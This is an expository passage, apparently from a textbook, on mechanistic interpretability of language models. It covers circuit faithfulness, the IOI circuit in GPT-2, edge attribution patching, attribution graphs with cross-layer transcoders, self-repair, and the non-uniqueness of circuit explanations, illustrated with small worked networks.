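A circuit's faithfulness is (circuit − empty) / (full − empty), where each term is the value of an output measure, such as a logit difference, and "empty" is its value with every component ablated. If the logit difference is 4 in the full model, −1 with everything ablated and 3 with only the circuit intact, the circuit's faithfulness is (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8.

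Faithfulness can fall below 0 or rise above 1. In the XOR network, with (1, 0) as the input and patches from (1, 1), y is 1 when we keep both units and 0 when we patch both. If we keep only h1, h2 takes its patched value of 1 and y is −1, so faithfulness is −1. If we keep only h2, h1 takes its patched value of 2 and y is 2, so faithfulness is 2. Faithfulness is 1 only if we keep both. If the patches come from (0, 0) instead, keeping h1 alone gives a faithfulness of 1, because h2 is 0 on both inputs and patching it changes nothing. The circuit for (1, 0) therefore has one unit or two, depending on which input supplies the patches.

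### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

The best-known circuit in a language model is the one GPT-2 small uses for the John and Mary task from earlier sections, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Across 100,000 examples, the model scored the correct name above the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with *path patching*, which replaces a head's activation only along chosen routes, such as the one straight to the logits. This separates the head's direct effect from its effect through other heads. The replacement activations came from sentences with three unrelated names. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. The researchers then looked for the earlier heads that influenced those, and repeated this step back towards the input.

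They ended up with 26 heads in seven groups, three of which carry out the main steps:

1. *Duplicate token heads*, at the second "John", attend to the first one and signal that this name has already occurred.
2. *S-inhibition heads* carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it keeps the next group from attending to "John".
3. *Name mover heads* attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

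Path patching shows that the name movers affect the model's output, but not that they copy names. To test for copying, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. For the name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Two other groups detect the repeated name in a different way. Another group, the negative name movers, lowers the score of the name it attends to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this may protect the model from being confidently wrong. The most surprising group, the *backup name mover heads*, normally does little of the copying but takes it over when someone ablates the regular name movers. Ablating the name movers therefore understates what they do in the undisturbed model, and the circuit a researcher finds depends on which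 heads are already missing.

Wang and colleagues held that a circuit should be faithful, *complete* (containing every node the model uses for the task) and *minimal* (containing no others). Their circuit did much better on tests of these criteria than a simpler circuit that was also faithful, but it failed the hardest test. It also leaves the MLPs running as usual without explaining them. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but the model could not do the task with all of those MLPs removed, so the circuit's 26 heads are not the whole mechanism.

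### Scoring every edge at once

Finding a circuit by hand is slow. An algorithm called ACDC, from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automates the search by removing edges one at a time and leaving out those that make little difference. With 32,000 edges, this still takes many runs. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) estimates every edge's effect from gradients instead:

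edge score = (change in the sending node's output) · (gradient of M with respect to the receiving node's input)

Here M is the output measure, and the change is the difference between the two prompts. The researcher then keeps the edges with the highest scores. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) credits this method to Syed and colleagues, and its integrated-gradients version, *EAP-IG*, to Hanna and colleagues.

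EAP has the same weakness as attribution patching. In the earlier example of patching s from (1, 1) into (1, 0), the gradient missed the effect of s through h2. The edge from s to h2 therefore scores 0 and would drop out of the circuit, although its true effect is −2. EAP-IG with five points beyond s = 1 gives the edge the correct score of −2.

Mueller and colleagues compared these methods on sentences with names, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. They used each method to find circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plotted faithfulness against size. The area under this curve is larger when a method finds parts that help the model do the task. The area between the curve and 1 measures how far the circuits depart from the model, in either direction. A circuit with a faithfulness of 2, like the one with only h2, improves the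 first measure and worsens the second.

The table gives some of their results on the second measure, where 0 is best.

| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Llama-3.1 8B, multiple choice | Llama-3.1 8B, harder science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, moving the inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
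| Integrated gradients for whole nodes | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

EAP-IG did best on average, although plain EAP beat it in the last two columns. Circuits made of whole nodes did much worse, probably because including a node brings in all of its outgoing edges. Patching each edge exactly was not always better than estimating its effect; exact patching scored 0.02 for GPT-2 small but 0.49 for Qwen. Because exact patching is slow, Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for it. They also point out that the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many together.

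Low scores on this measure are weak evidence about small circuits, the ones a person might hope to read. Circuits with under 1% of the edges, or about 320 in GPT-2 small, cover only 1% of the curve's horizontal axis, so a method could fail completely at those sizes and its score would worsen by less than 0.02.

The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit. A method's score on this model is how often it ranks an edge in the circuit above one outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. The best version of EAP-IG scored 0.81, and exact patching scored 0.28.

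Later work has extended the comparison. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) modifies how EAP passes gradients back through the network. Arora and colleagues found that RelP, their method for scoring neurons, also worked well for edges between whole heads and MLPs. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) trains a method to produce the scores and adds neurons and sparse autoencoder features to the benchmark's units.

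### How much circuits vary

If a circuit describes the network, small changes to the analysis should leave the circuit mostly unchanged. A common measure of overlap is the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 16 have an index of 16/184, or about 0.09.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports overlaps this low between circuits for the same task. In the *greater-than task*, a model must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Changing how EAP-IG combined scores across prompts, and what it patched in, reduced the index to 0.086 in a Llama model. On the task with names, the circuits found by two variants of EAP had an overlap of only 0.071.

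Resampling the prompts also changes the circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) proposes a method called CEAP, whose circuits were at least as stable under resampling as EAP-IG's and about as faithful. It also finds that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits. Some of the variation is therefore noise that a better method can reduce, but some reflects real differences in how the model handles different wordings, which combining all the templates would hide.

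The choice of algorithm can matter even more. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares circuits with the same number of edges. In the four larger models tested, circuits found by EAP-IG kept 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while circuits found by ACDC kept 79–99%. EAP-IG needed many more edges to match ACDC. This is compatible with EAP-IG's good results on the benchmark, which gives most of its weight to large circuits.

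Khadka recommends two controls. Removing the circuit from the full model should destroy the behavior, and a random circuit of the same size should fail to reproduce it. Khadka trained a program to remove edges from the 3,000 that EAP-IG ranked highest. On the task of choosing "he" in a sentence about "Dave", the program found a circuit of 628 edges with a faithfulness of 0.997, which passed both controls. After a little more training, it found one with 390 edges and a faithfulness of 0.995. Passing the controls therefore shows that a circuit contains something the behavior needs, but not that the behavior needs every edge in the circuit.

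### Building an attribution graph

A whole attention head or MLP takes part in many behaviors, so a circuit made of them may be faithful but hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) instead built graphs of learned features. Each *attribution graph* describes how a model produced one token on one prompt. They developed the method at Anthropic on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

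The first step replaces the MLPs with a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones:

features at layer k = JumpReLU(W_enc × stream at layer k)

estimated MLP output at layer l = sum over layers k = 1 to l of (W_dec from k to l × features at layer k)

JumpReLU returns 0 below a learned threshold and leaves larger numbers unchanged. As with other transcoders, training rewards accurate estimates and few active features. The largest version for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active at each token. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active.

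When these estimates replaced the research model's MLPs, its top token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. To exclude easy cases, the test used only prompts that the original answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Even so, the replacement alone is too inaccurate to substitute for the model, because its errors build up from layer to layer.

The next two steps give the replacement model exactly the same residual stream and logits as the original on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues first fix the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values from the original model's run. They then add the transcoder's error as a constant for each MLP at each token. In the graph, these constants are *error nodes*, which affect later nodes but have no inputs and no interpretation. The exact match is not evidence that the features are right, because the error nodes would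 restore the original output even if every feature were useless.

With attention and rescaling fixed, a signal passing from one feature to the next goes only through additions and multiplications by constants. The edge weight is therefore simply

edge weight = activation of the earlier feature × fixed weight between the two features

Suppose a feature with a threshold of 1 receives 2 × 1.5 = 3 from one feature, 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5 from another and 0.3 from an error node. The total, 2.8, exceeds the threshold, so the feature's activation is 2.8. The three edges account for all of it, without the approximation error that affects attribution patching. But the weights are exact only for this replacement model on this prompt. They also don't describe what happens when the total falls below the threshold. Without the first feature, the total would be −0.2, but the activation would be 0.

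A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential ones. To measure influence, they ignore the signs of the edge weights and scale the weights entering each node so that they add up to 1. If a feature supplies 50% of the input to a second feature, which supplies 40% of the input to a logit, that path has a strength of 0.2. A node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes to about a tenth while losing about 20% of the explained behavior. The researchers then group similar features by hand into *supernodes*.

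The same calculation shows how much of an answer the graph leaves unexplained. In one example graph from the research model, about 61% of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt, and the rest came from error nodes. With separate transcoders for each layer, the prompt's share was only 37% for the same prompt.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It might work out the state first, or it might have memorized a link between the two cities.

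The attribution graph contains two routes from "Dallas" to "Austin". In the first, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and the word "capital" activates features that favor naming a capital. These two groups together activate features for saying "Austin". The second route goes directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in the original model. They named and grouped the features before seeing the results. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group but left the "say a capital" group largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" group made the model name things that aren't capitals.

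The most convincing test replaced the middle step. The researchers found a group of features for "California" using a similar prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is hard to explain if the model had only memorized that Dallas goes with Austin. Substituting places that aren't US states also worked, though some needed stronger activation.

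Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say their published examples are the successes. Error nodes can make up much of a graph when the prompt is unusual. For a request for malicious code written in garbled capitals, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace why the model refused. The graphs also show only active features, although an answer may depend on a feature being kept inactive. The method holds attention patterns fixed, a limitation that led to a new version.

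### Explaining where attention goes

On the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, but this only shows that the model copied the name. The graph doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting question, because the method takes the attention weights as given.

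Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this a few months later. Before the final conversion to attention weights, a head's score for looking from one token to another is

score = (stream at the looking token) · W · (stream at the other token)

where W combines the head's query and key weights. If each stream is a sum of features, plus a constant and an error, the score is a sum over pairs, with one member of each pair from each token. Two features of sizes 2 and 3 with a weight of 0.5 between them contribute 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3 to the score. The researchers also calculated how much each head contributes to an edge, so they knew which heads' scores to examine.

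For "Aunt Sally", the important heads tended to attend both to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from these heads' input at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and gave common names for aunts instead. To get this effect, they had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads. When they froze attention in the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

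The method also helped explain a model's answer to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The old graph showed only that the model had copied the letter B. The attention heads involved attended to features marking an option as correct. Weakening these features on option B and strengthening them on another option changed the model's answer.

Following individual heads through many layers would involve too many routes, so the new version uses a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer. As a result, effects that pass through an MLP are no longer linear, and their edge weights may be accurate only very close to the original activations. Attention also depends on competition between tokens, and researchers still have to look by hand for why a head did not attend elsewhere.

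### From the replacement to the model

As the XOR example in the previous section showed, a transcoder can reproduce the right outputs through a different computation. A small network built by hand shows that a cross-layer transcoder can even skip a step. Its inputs a, b, c and d are each 1 or −1, and it checks whether a differs from b *and* c differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

- e1 = ReLU(a − b − 1)
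- e2 = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- e3 = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- e4 = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one unit, r = ReLU(e1 + e2 + e3 + e4 − 1). If a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, then e1 and e3 are 1 and r is 1. If the values in only one pair differ, e1 + e2 + e3 + e4 is 1 and r is 0.

Researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly but never used a feature in the second layer. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table: each of the four inputs with a positive answer had its own feature, which wrote the correct values for both the first layer and r. A graph based on this transcoder has one arrow from the inputs to the first layer and another from the inputs straight to r, but in the real network r depends on the first layer and fails without it.

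The training penalty encourages this because it depends on the combined length of all the vectors a feature writes. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers has a combined length of √2, or about 1.41, while two separate features, each writing one of those vectors, would have a total of 2. Per-layer transcoders can't reduce the penalty this way, because each of their features writes to only one layer.

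Real models show signs of the same tendency. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, cross-layer graphs traced nearly all contributions to the first two layers. These results fit the explanation but don't prove that the graphs are missing steps, since nobody knows the correct circuits.

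Ameisen and colleagues had warned of this risk. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, which cross-layer transcoders reduced to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, and little is lost if the later features only keep the signal strong. But it also hides how the "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features in the per-layer graph reinforced each other.

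A missing step matters much more to someone who wants to know whether a model works out an intermediate result or recalls a memorized answer than to someone who only wants to predict the model's answers. The lookup table leaves out the intermediate result, so it makes a computed answer look memorized. It may still be good enough for prediction, as long as its predictions stay correct on new inputs.

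Anthropic's researchers reply that they treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it on the original model. How well such a test detects a mistaken graph depends on the intervention. In the handmade network, removing everything that a lookup feature writes turns r off, as the mistaken graph predicts. Removing only what the feature writes to the first layer reveals the mistake, because the graph predicts that r stays at 1, but in the real network r falls to 0.

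Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. To change a feature, they recalculate the MLP outputs over a range of layers and hold them at the new values, with attention fixed. Within that range, the direct effect of one feature on another must match the graph, so a match there doesn't confirm the graph. The informative results are effects that pass through further features beyond that range, especially changes in the model's answer.

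They measured how well the graphs predict such effects by removing features one at a time on 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect. They also compared how a disturbance changed the corrected replacement model and the original. One layer after the disturbance, the two patterns of change had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they differed more in later layers, especially in size, so longer chains of steps need more checking.

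The published experiments are also fairly coarse. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, chose the range of layers with the largest effect, and often had to push activations to negative values to change the answer. Predictions of the effects can also be only roughly right, as in the addition problem 36 + 59. Suppressing the features for the final digit 6 made Haiku answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91.

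In the graph for the Dallas prompt, this criticism applies most to the direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin". A cross-layer transcoder tends to skip intermediate steps, so some of that route could be an artifact. That tendency can't easily explain why a "Texas" step appears, and the change to "Sacramento" is evidence that the original model has that step too.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes an independent test of the method on the greater-than task, which has a known circuit. The test used a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, and the resulting replacement model predicted tokens with 59% accuracy. Hanna and colleagues had previously found neurons for this task that raise the scores of years after the one in the prompt and lower those of earlier years.

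The replication found many relevant features, but they only partly matched the known neurons. The highest-ranked feature promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even after 90. Another contributed only when the starting year was 11, which looks more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison. An unexpected feature promoted even years after odd ones and also responded to the "and" in "pros and cons".

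Goodfire gives two possible reasons for the differences. Its researchers selected features using a single prompt, while Hanna and colleagues had combined many. Goodfire also measured each feature's direct effect on the logits in isolation, which may not suit features that write to several layers. The results confirm that other groups can build these graphs and find meaningful features in them, but they are weaker evidence that the features reproduce the original mechanism, even though the task was chosen because that mechanism was already known.

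## Redundant pathways and explanations that fit equally well

Two analyses of the same behavior may find different circuits because one is noisy, or because the network has several pathways to the same output, each sufficient on its own. Philosophers call the second case *overdetermination*. It limits what any analysis can establish, even with a complete record and no noise.

### A network with two pathways

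*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates the problem with a very small network. Its input X is 0 or 1, and two units copy it:

- A = X
- B = X
- Y = A or B

Y is 1 if at least one of the units is 1, so Y always equals X. Either copy of X is enough to produce the output, whereas the copy of x1 in h3 of the XOR network has no effect on that network's output.

A circuit in this network can contain A, B, both or neither. To test one, we set the units outside it to 0 and compare its output with the full network's. With only A or only B left, Y still equals X on both inputs. The circuit {A, B} is the full network, so it passes too. The empty circuit fails because it outputs 0 when X is 1. Three circuits are therefore perfectly faithful, and the test can't distinguish them because there are no other inputs to try.

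Preferring the smallest circuit rules out {A, B} but doesn't help us choose between {A} and {B}. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any rule that doesn't depend on how the units are labeled must give {A} and {B} the same score.

Interventions on single units settle which of several equally well-fitting circuits is right. A circuit that contains the changed unit predicts the output using the unit's new value, while a circuit without it predicts that the output will stay the same.

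| Input and intervention | Full network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0, A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 1, A set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, B set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only {A, B} is right every time. The second and fourth rows are ordinary ablations, and neither changes the output, which is 1 whenever X is 1. These two runs rule out {A} and {B} as complete explanations, because each wrongly predicts an output of 0 when its unit is set to 0. But someone who measured importance by ablating one unit at a time would conclude from the same runs that neither unit matters.

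A question is *identifiable* if the permitted evidence fits only one explanation. "Which circuit produces Y?" is not identifiable from the outputs of the undisturbed network, but becomes identifiable once we can set A and B separately. The network is the same in both cases, so identifiability depends on the question and the evidence as well as the network.

Redundancy also creates a conflict between the usual standards for a circuit. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) develops statistical tests of whether a circuit performs about as well as the full model, includes all the information critical to the task, and is as small as possible. No circuit in the two-pathway network meets all three standards. {A} leaves out B, which can do the task on its own, and {A, B} is larger than necessary.

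### Questions, candidate explanations and errors

The example comes from a general framework in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which treats an explanation as a simpler stand-in for the network. Researchers judge it by how well it answers a stated set of questions about the network. They have to specify

- the questions, and how much weight each one gets
- the explanations they allow, such as circuits or linear probes
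- a measure of the error D between two answers.

The score of an explanation e is then

error(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

For the two-pathway network, suppose that X is equally often 0 and 1, that D is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and that five questions have equal weight: what is Y with no intervention, with A set to 0, with A set to 1, with B set to 0, and with B set to 1? The errors are 0.7 for the empty circuit, 0.2 for {A}, 0.2 for {B} and 0 for {A, B}. The task is identifiable because exactly one allowed explanation, {A, B}, has the lowest error. With only the first question, {A}, {B} and {A, B} would tie at 0.

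Familiar scores fit the same pattern. For example, researchers measure a linear probe's accuracy by asking which label goes with each activation, allowing only linear maps from activations to labels, and counting the wrong labels.

The framework distinguishes four ways in which an analysis can go wrong:

- *Estimation error*: the result changes with the random seed, the sample of prompts or the settings, or the researcher has not corrected for many tests.
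- *Misspecification*: even the best allowed explanation fits poorly. If we allow only weighted sums of x1 and x2 plus a constant, the best fit to the XOR network's output is a constant 0.5.
- *Non-identifiability*: several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as {A} and {B} do.
- *Mismatch with the claim*: the researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another, as in the earlier example of a probe on h3.

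More data reduces estimation error but doesn't help with non-identifiability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends different remedies depending on the cause. If the records are compatible with many explanations, as is common with probes and attribution scores, researchers can restrict the explanations they allow. If the network has redundant pathways, they need to ask more revealing questions, usually through more targeted interventions. If several explanations still fit equally well, they should report all of them. Without interventions on the two-pathway network, they should report that either pathway is enough.

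When at least one explanation answers every question perfectly, removing questions can only enlarge the set of perfect explanations, so a researcher can't make an explanation unique by narrowing the questions. Adding questions can only shrink the set, but a long enough list of interventions may rule out every explanation shorter than the full network, which always has an error of 0. This happens in the two-pathway network, where the winning circuit is the whole network.

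The framework also lets researchers choose the questions, so they could pick ones that favor the explanation they prefer. The paper's safeguard is disclosure, which lets readers see what the researcher assumed. Choosing interventions is a harder problem. We knew in advance which ones would separate A from B, but in a large network, two pathways may be redundant on only some inputs, and nobody knows beforehand which interventions will reveal this.

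### Self-repair in language models

McGrath and colleagues found that a language model can partly make up for an ablated layer. They studied a seven-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts. For each layer, they measured its direct contribution to the logit of the model's top token, then ablated the layer and measured how much that logit changed. For most layers and prompts, the change was smaller than the direct contribution. They had expected it to be larger, because ablating a layer also removes information that later layers would use.

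When the researchers ablated a layer, later layers changed their outputs. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 add much more to the correct answer's logit. The researchers called this the *Hydra effect*. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less after an ablation. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, ablating a layer that contributes 1 to a logit lowers the logit by only 0.3.

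In the XOR network with the extra unit h4, described in the section on interventions, h4 cancels the whole effect of ablating h2 on the input (1, 1).

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect with smaller ablations and ordinary text. They ablated one attention head at a time in several families of models and calculated

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

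For example, if a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the model overcompensated, and ablating a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

Part of the effect comes from the final rescaling, which involves no backup unit at all. If r is the number by which the model divides the residual stream before the ablation and r′ is the number afterwards, and no other unit responds, then

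change in logit = (r/r′ − 1) × original logit + (r/r′) × change in direct effect

Removing a head tends to make the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions are scaled up. Suppose the original logit is 10, the ratio of the old divisor to the new one (r/r′) is 1.02, and the head's contribution of 0.5 disappears. The logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so rescaling offsets 0.19 of the loss. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling compensates for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The effect also depends on the kind of ablation. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head contributed most, resample ablation reduced the divisor 91% of the time and zero ablation reduced it every time.

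Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what a head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the two together add 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons in the last MLP layer often did much of the cancelling, but they were different neurons on different prompts.

These mechanisms make the name "self-repair" somewhat misleading. Rushing and Nanda now think that much of the effect may be a by-product of putting a model into states it never normally reaches, though they at first assumed that the repair was purposeful. Wang and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2's backup heads might result from dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, but McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout.

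Rushing and Nanda also discuss the possibility that each layer refines a draft answer in the residual stream. A later head could then do a job that an earlier head left undone. GPT-2's backup heads fit this idea, since they also copy names in ordinary text when nothing has been ablated. However, some heads with very basic jobs don't seem to have replacements.

Incomplete self-repair is a manageable problem in circuit searches. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so they usually stand out even if ablation understates their effects, though heads near the cutoff may be misclassified. When the compensation is complete, as in the two-pathway network, even an important component can show no effect when ablated.

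Self-repair also makes it unclear which unit is responsible for an output. McGrath and colleagues ask whether it is the layer that acted in the intact network or the layers that would have compensated for its removal. They suggest looking to Halpern's theory of *actual causality*. In some versions of this theory, A is a cause of Y = 1 in the two-pathway network because Y depends on A when B is held at 0. To apply this to a language model, a researcher would first have to find the unit that corresponds to B.

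### Two nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Backup heads contribute little until someone ablates the main heads, while A and B both carry the input all the time. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, argue that language models also have several distinct circuits for one task during normal operation. They searched GPT-2 for a circuit that solves the John and Mary task when all edges outside the circuit are set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges.

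The search produced one circuit of 1,158 edges and another of 1,289, each less than 4% of the total. Both ranked the correct name higher on every prompt, yet they shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.041. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, although two random circuits of these sizes would share only about 46 edges. As they extended the search to 20 circuits, the set of edges common to all kept shrinking. They also found a three-edge circuit, and when they excluded any one of its edges, they could still find other good circuits.

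Removing either of the two large circuits from the model reduced its accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. Each circuit therefore passes the removal test that Khadka recommends. But removing the first circuit leaves about 93% of the second circuit's edges in place. The shared edges may be essential, or the rest of the model may interfere when left running. Either way, a circuit can pass the removal test without being the only one that can do the task.

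It is less clear whether both circuits operate in the undisturbed model. Testing them meant setting about 96% of the edges to zero, which creates a highly unnatural state. A search over so many combinations may find one that works only in that state. Liu and Chen found a related problem with optimized interventions. Accuracy also measures only which name scores higher, not by how much. Still, the experiment gives good reason not to call a circuit *the* mechanism just because it works in isolation. Chen and colleagues similarly regard the circuits that researchers find as meaningful, but as one possible account among many.

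### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues listed all the circuits in their small XOR network, which nobody can do for GPT-2. They found the 85 perfect circuits mentioned in the first section, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each.

A reading treats each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. It has to be consistent, meaning that the gates in one layer determine those in the next. In the hand-built XOR network, the unit h1 takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs. If we count only 0 as "false", h1 means "at least one input is 1". If we count both 0 and 1 as "false", it means "both inputs are 1". Only the first meaning gives a consistent reading, because the unit h2 can only mean "both inputs are 1". If h1 meant that as well, both units would be false on (0, 0) and on (1, 0). Those inputs have different outputs, so no gate could compute the output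 from the two units.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and searching for neurons that could carry out each step. They accepted a match only if copying in activations from other inputs always produced the output the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm. Adding the 45,543 readings of circuits brings the total to 45,702 explanations for the small network.

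These numbers depend on what counts as a different explanation. In the hand-built network, {h1, h2} and {h1, h2, h3} both compute XOR, but the larger circuit only adds a unit that does nothing, so we can choose between them by preferring the smaller one. Some of the 85 circuits may differ in similarly trivial ways. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments.

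The researchers then trained many more networks. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit counts are underestimates because the researchers skipped the largest circuits to keep the search manageable.

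Training a network on several tasks had the opposite effect. When a network with three neurons per layer learned more logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, up to about four gates, after which the change was no longer statistically significant. Having more to learn probably leaves a network with fewer spare units. Language models are vastly larger than these networks but also learn vastly more, and the experiments don't show which effect is stronger at that scale.

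To see whether the problem is limited to such small networks, Méloux and colleagues tried a somewhat larger one, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They searched its last few layers exhaustively and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced what those layers do. Any working circuit in the earlier layers can be combined with any of these, so the full network has either no working circuit or at least 3,209. They had deliberately made the last layers only three neurons wide, so the network is still far from a language model. The two GPT-2 circuits are more direct evidence about language models, although the search that found them was not exhaustive.

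### Every subset of twelve neurons

A complete count is possible in a language model if it covers only a few neurons. The single-author preprint *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) makes such a count in response to a demonstration by Goodfire. Goodfire gave the language model Qwen3-32B a riddle whose answer is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. After Goodfire removed 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", the film's hero, and gave "Scar" a probability of 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91.

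Yavuz accepts that the 18 neurons matter, but points out that the demonstration doesn't show how many of them are necessary or whether others could have the same effect. The 32-billion-parameter model was too large for the available hardware, so Yavuz selected groups of 12 neurons in models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. A group of 12 neurons has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

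The first experiment used multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Zeroing the 12 selected neurons reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random ones had almost no effect. The selected neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to their combined effect, and zeroing the group had a similar effect on reworded questions and new ones. By the usual standards, these neurons appear to be part of how the model recalls capitals.

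But when Yavuz resampled their activations, replacing them with values from other questions about capitals, the preference hardly changed. The neurons had almost the same activations on every question, so zeroing them had removed a constant that later units rely on, not information about Paris. Comparing the group with random neurons did not reveal this. Similarly, deleting the bias of h2 in the XOR network changes the output on (1, 0) from 1 to −1, even though the bias is the same for every input and carries no information about any of them.

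The second experiment used questions with two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz patched in activations from a question that asked only for the first step's answer, in this case Simba. Across three models, this made the first step's answer the preferred one in 28 of 32 cases. Patching random neurons never had this effect. Patching the whole group of neurons was rarely necessary to change the preferred answer. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that did so had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model.

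In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer. This resembles the two-pathway network, but it can also occur when the neurons' effects simply add. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the model's preference for "Scar" by 1 regardless of the others, so that none is a backup for another. If the preference starts at 3.5, any four neurons are enough to reverse it, so the group contains three separate subsets that work. If it starts at 6.5, seven neurons are needed, and any two sets of seven must overlap.

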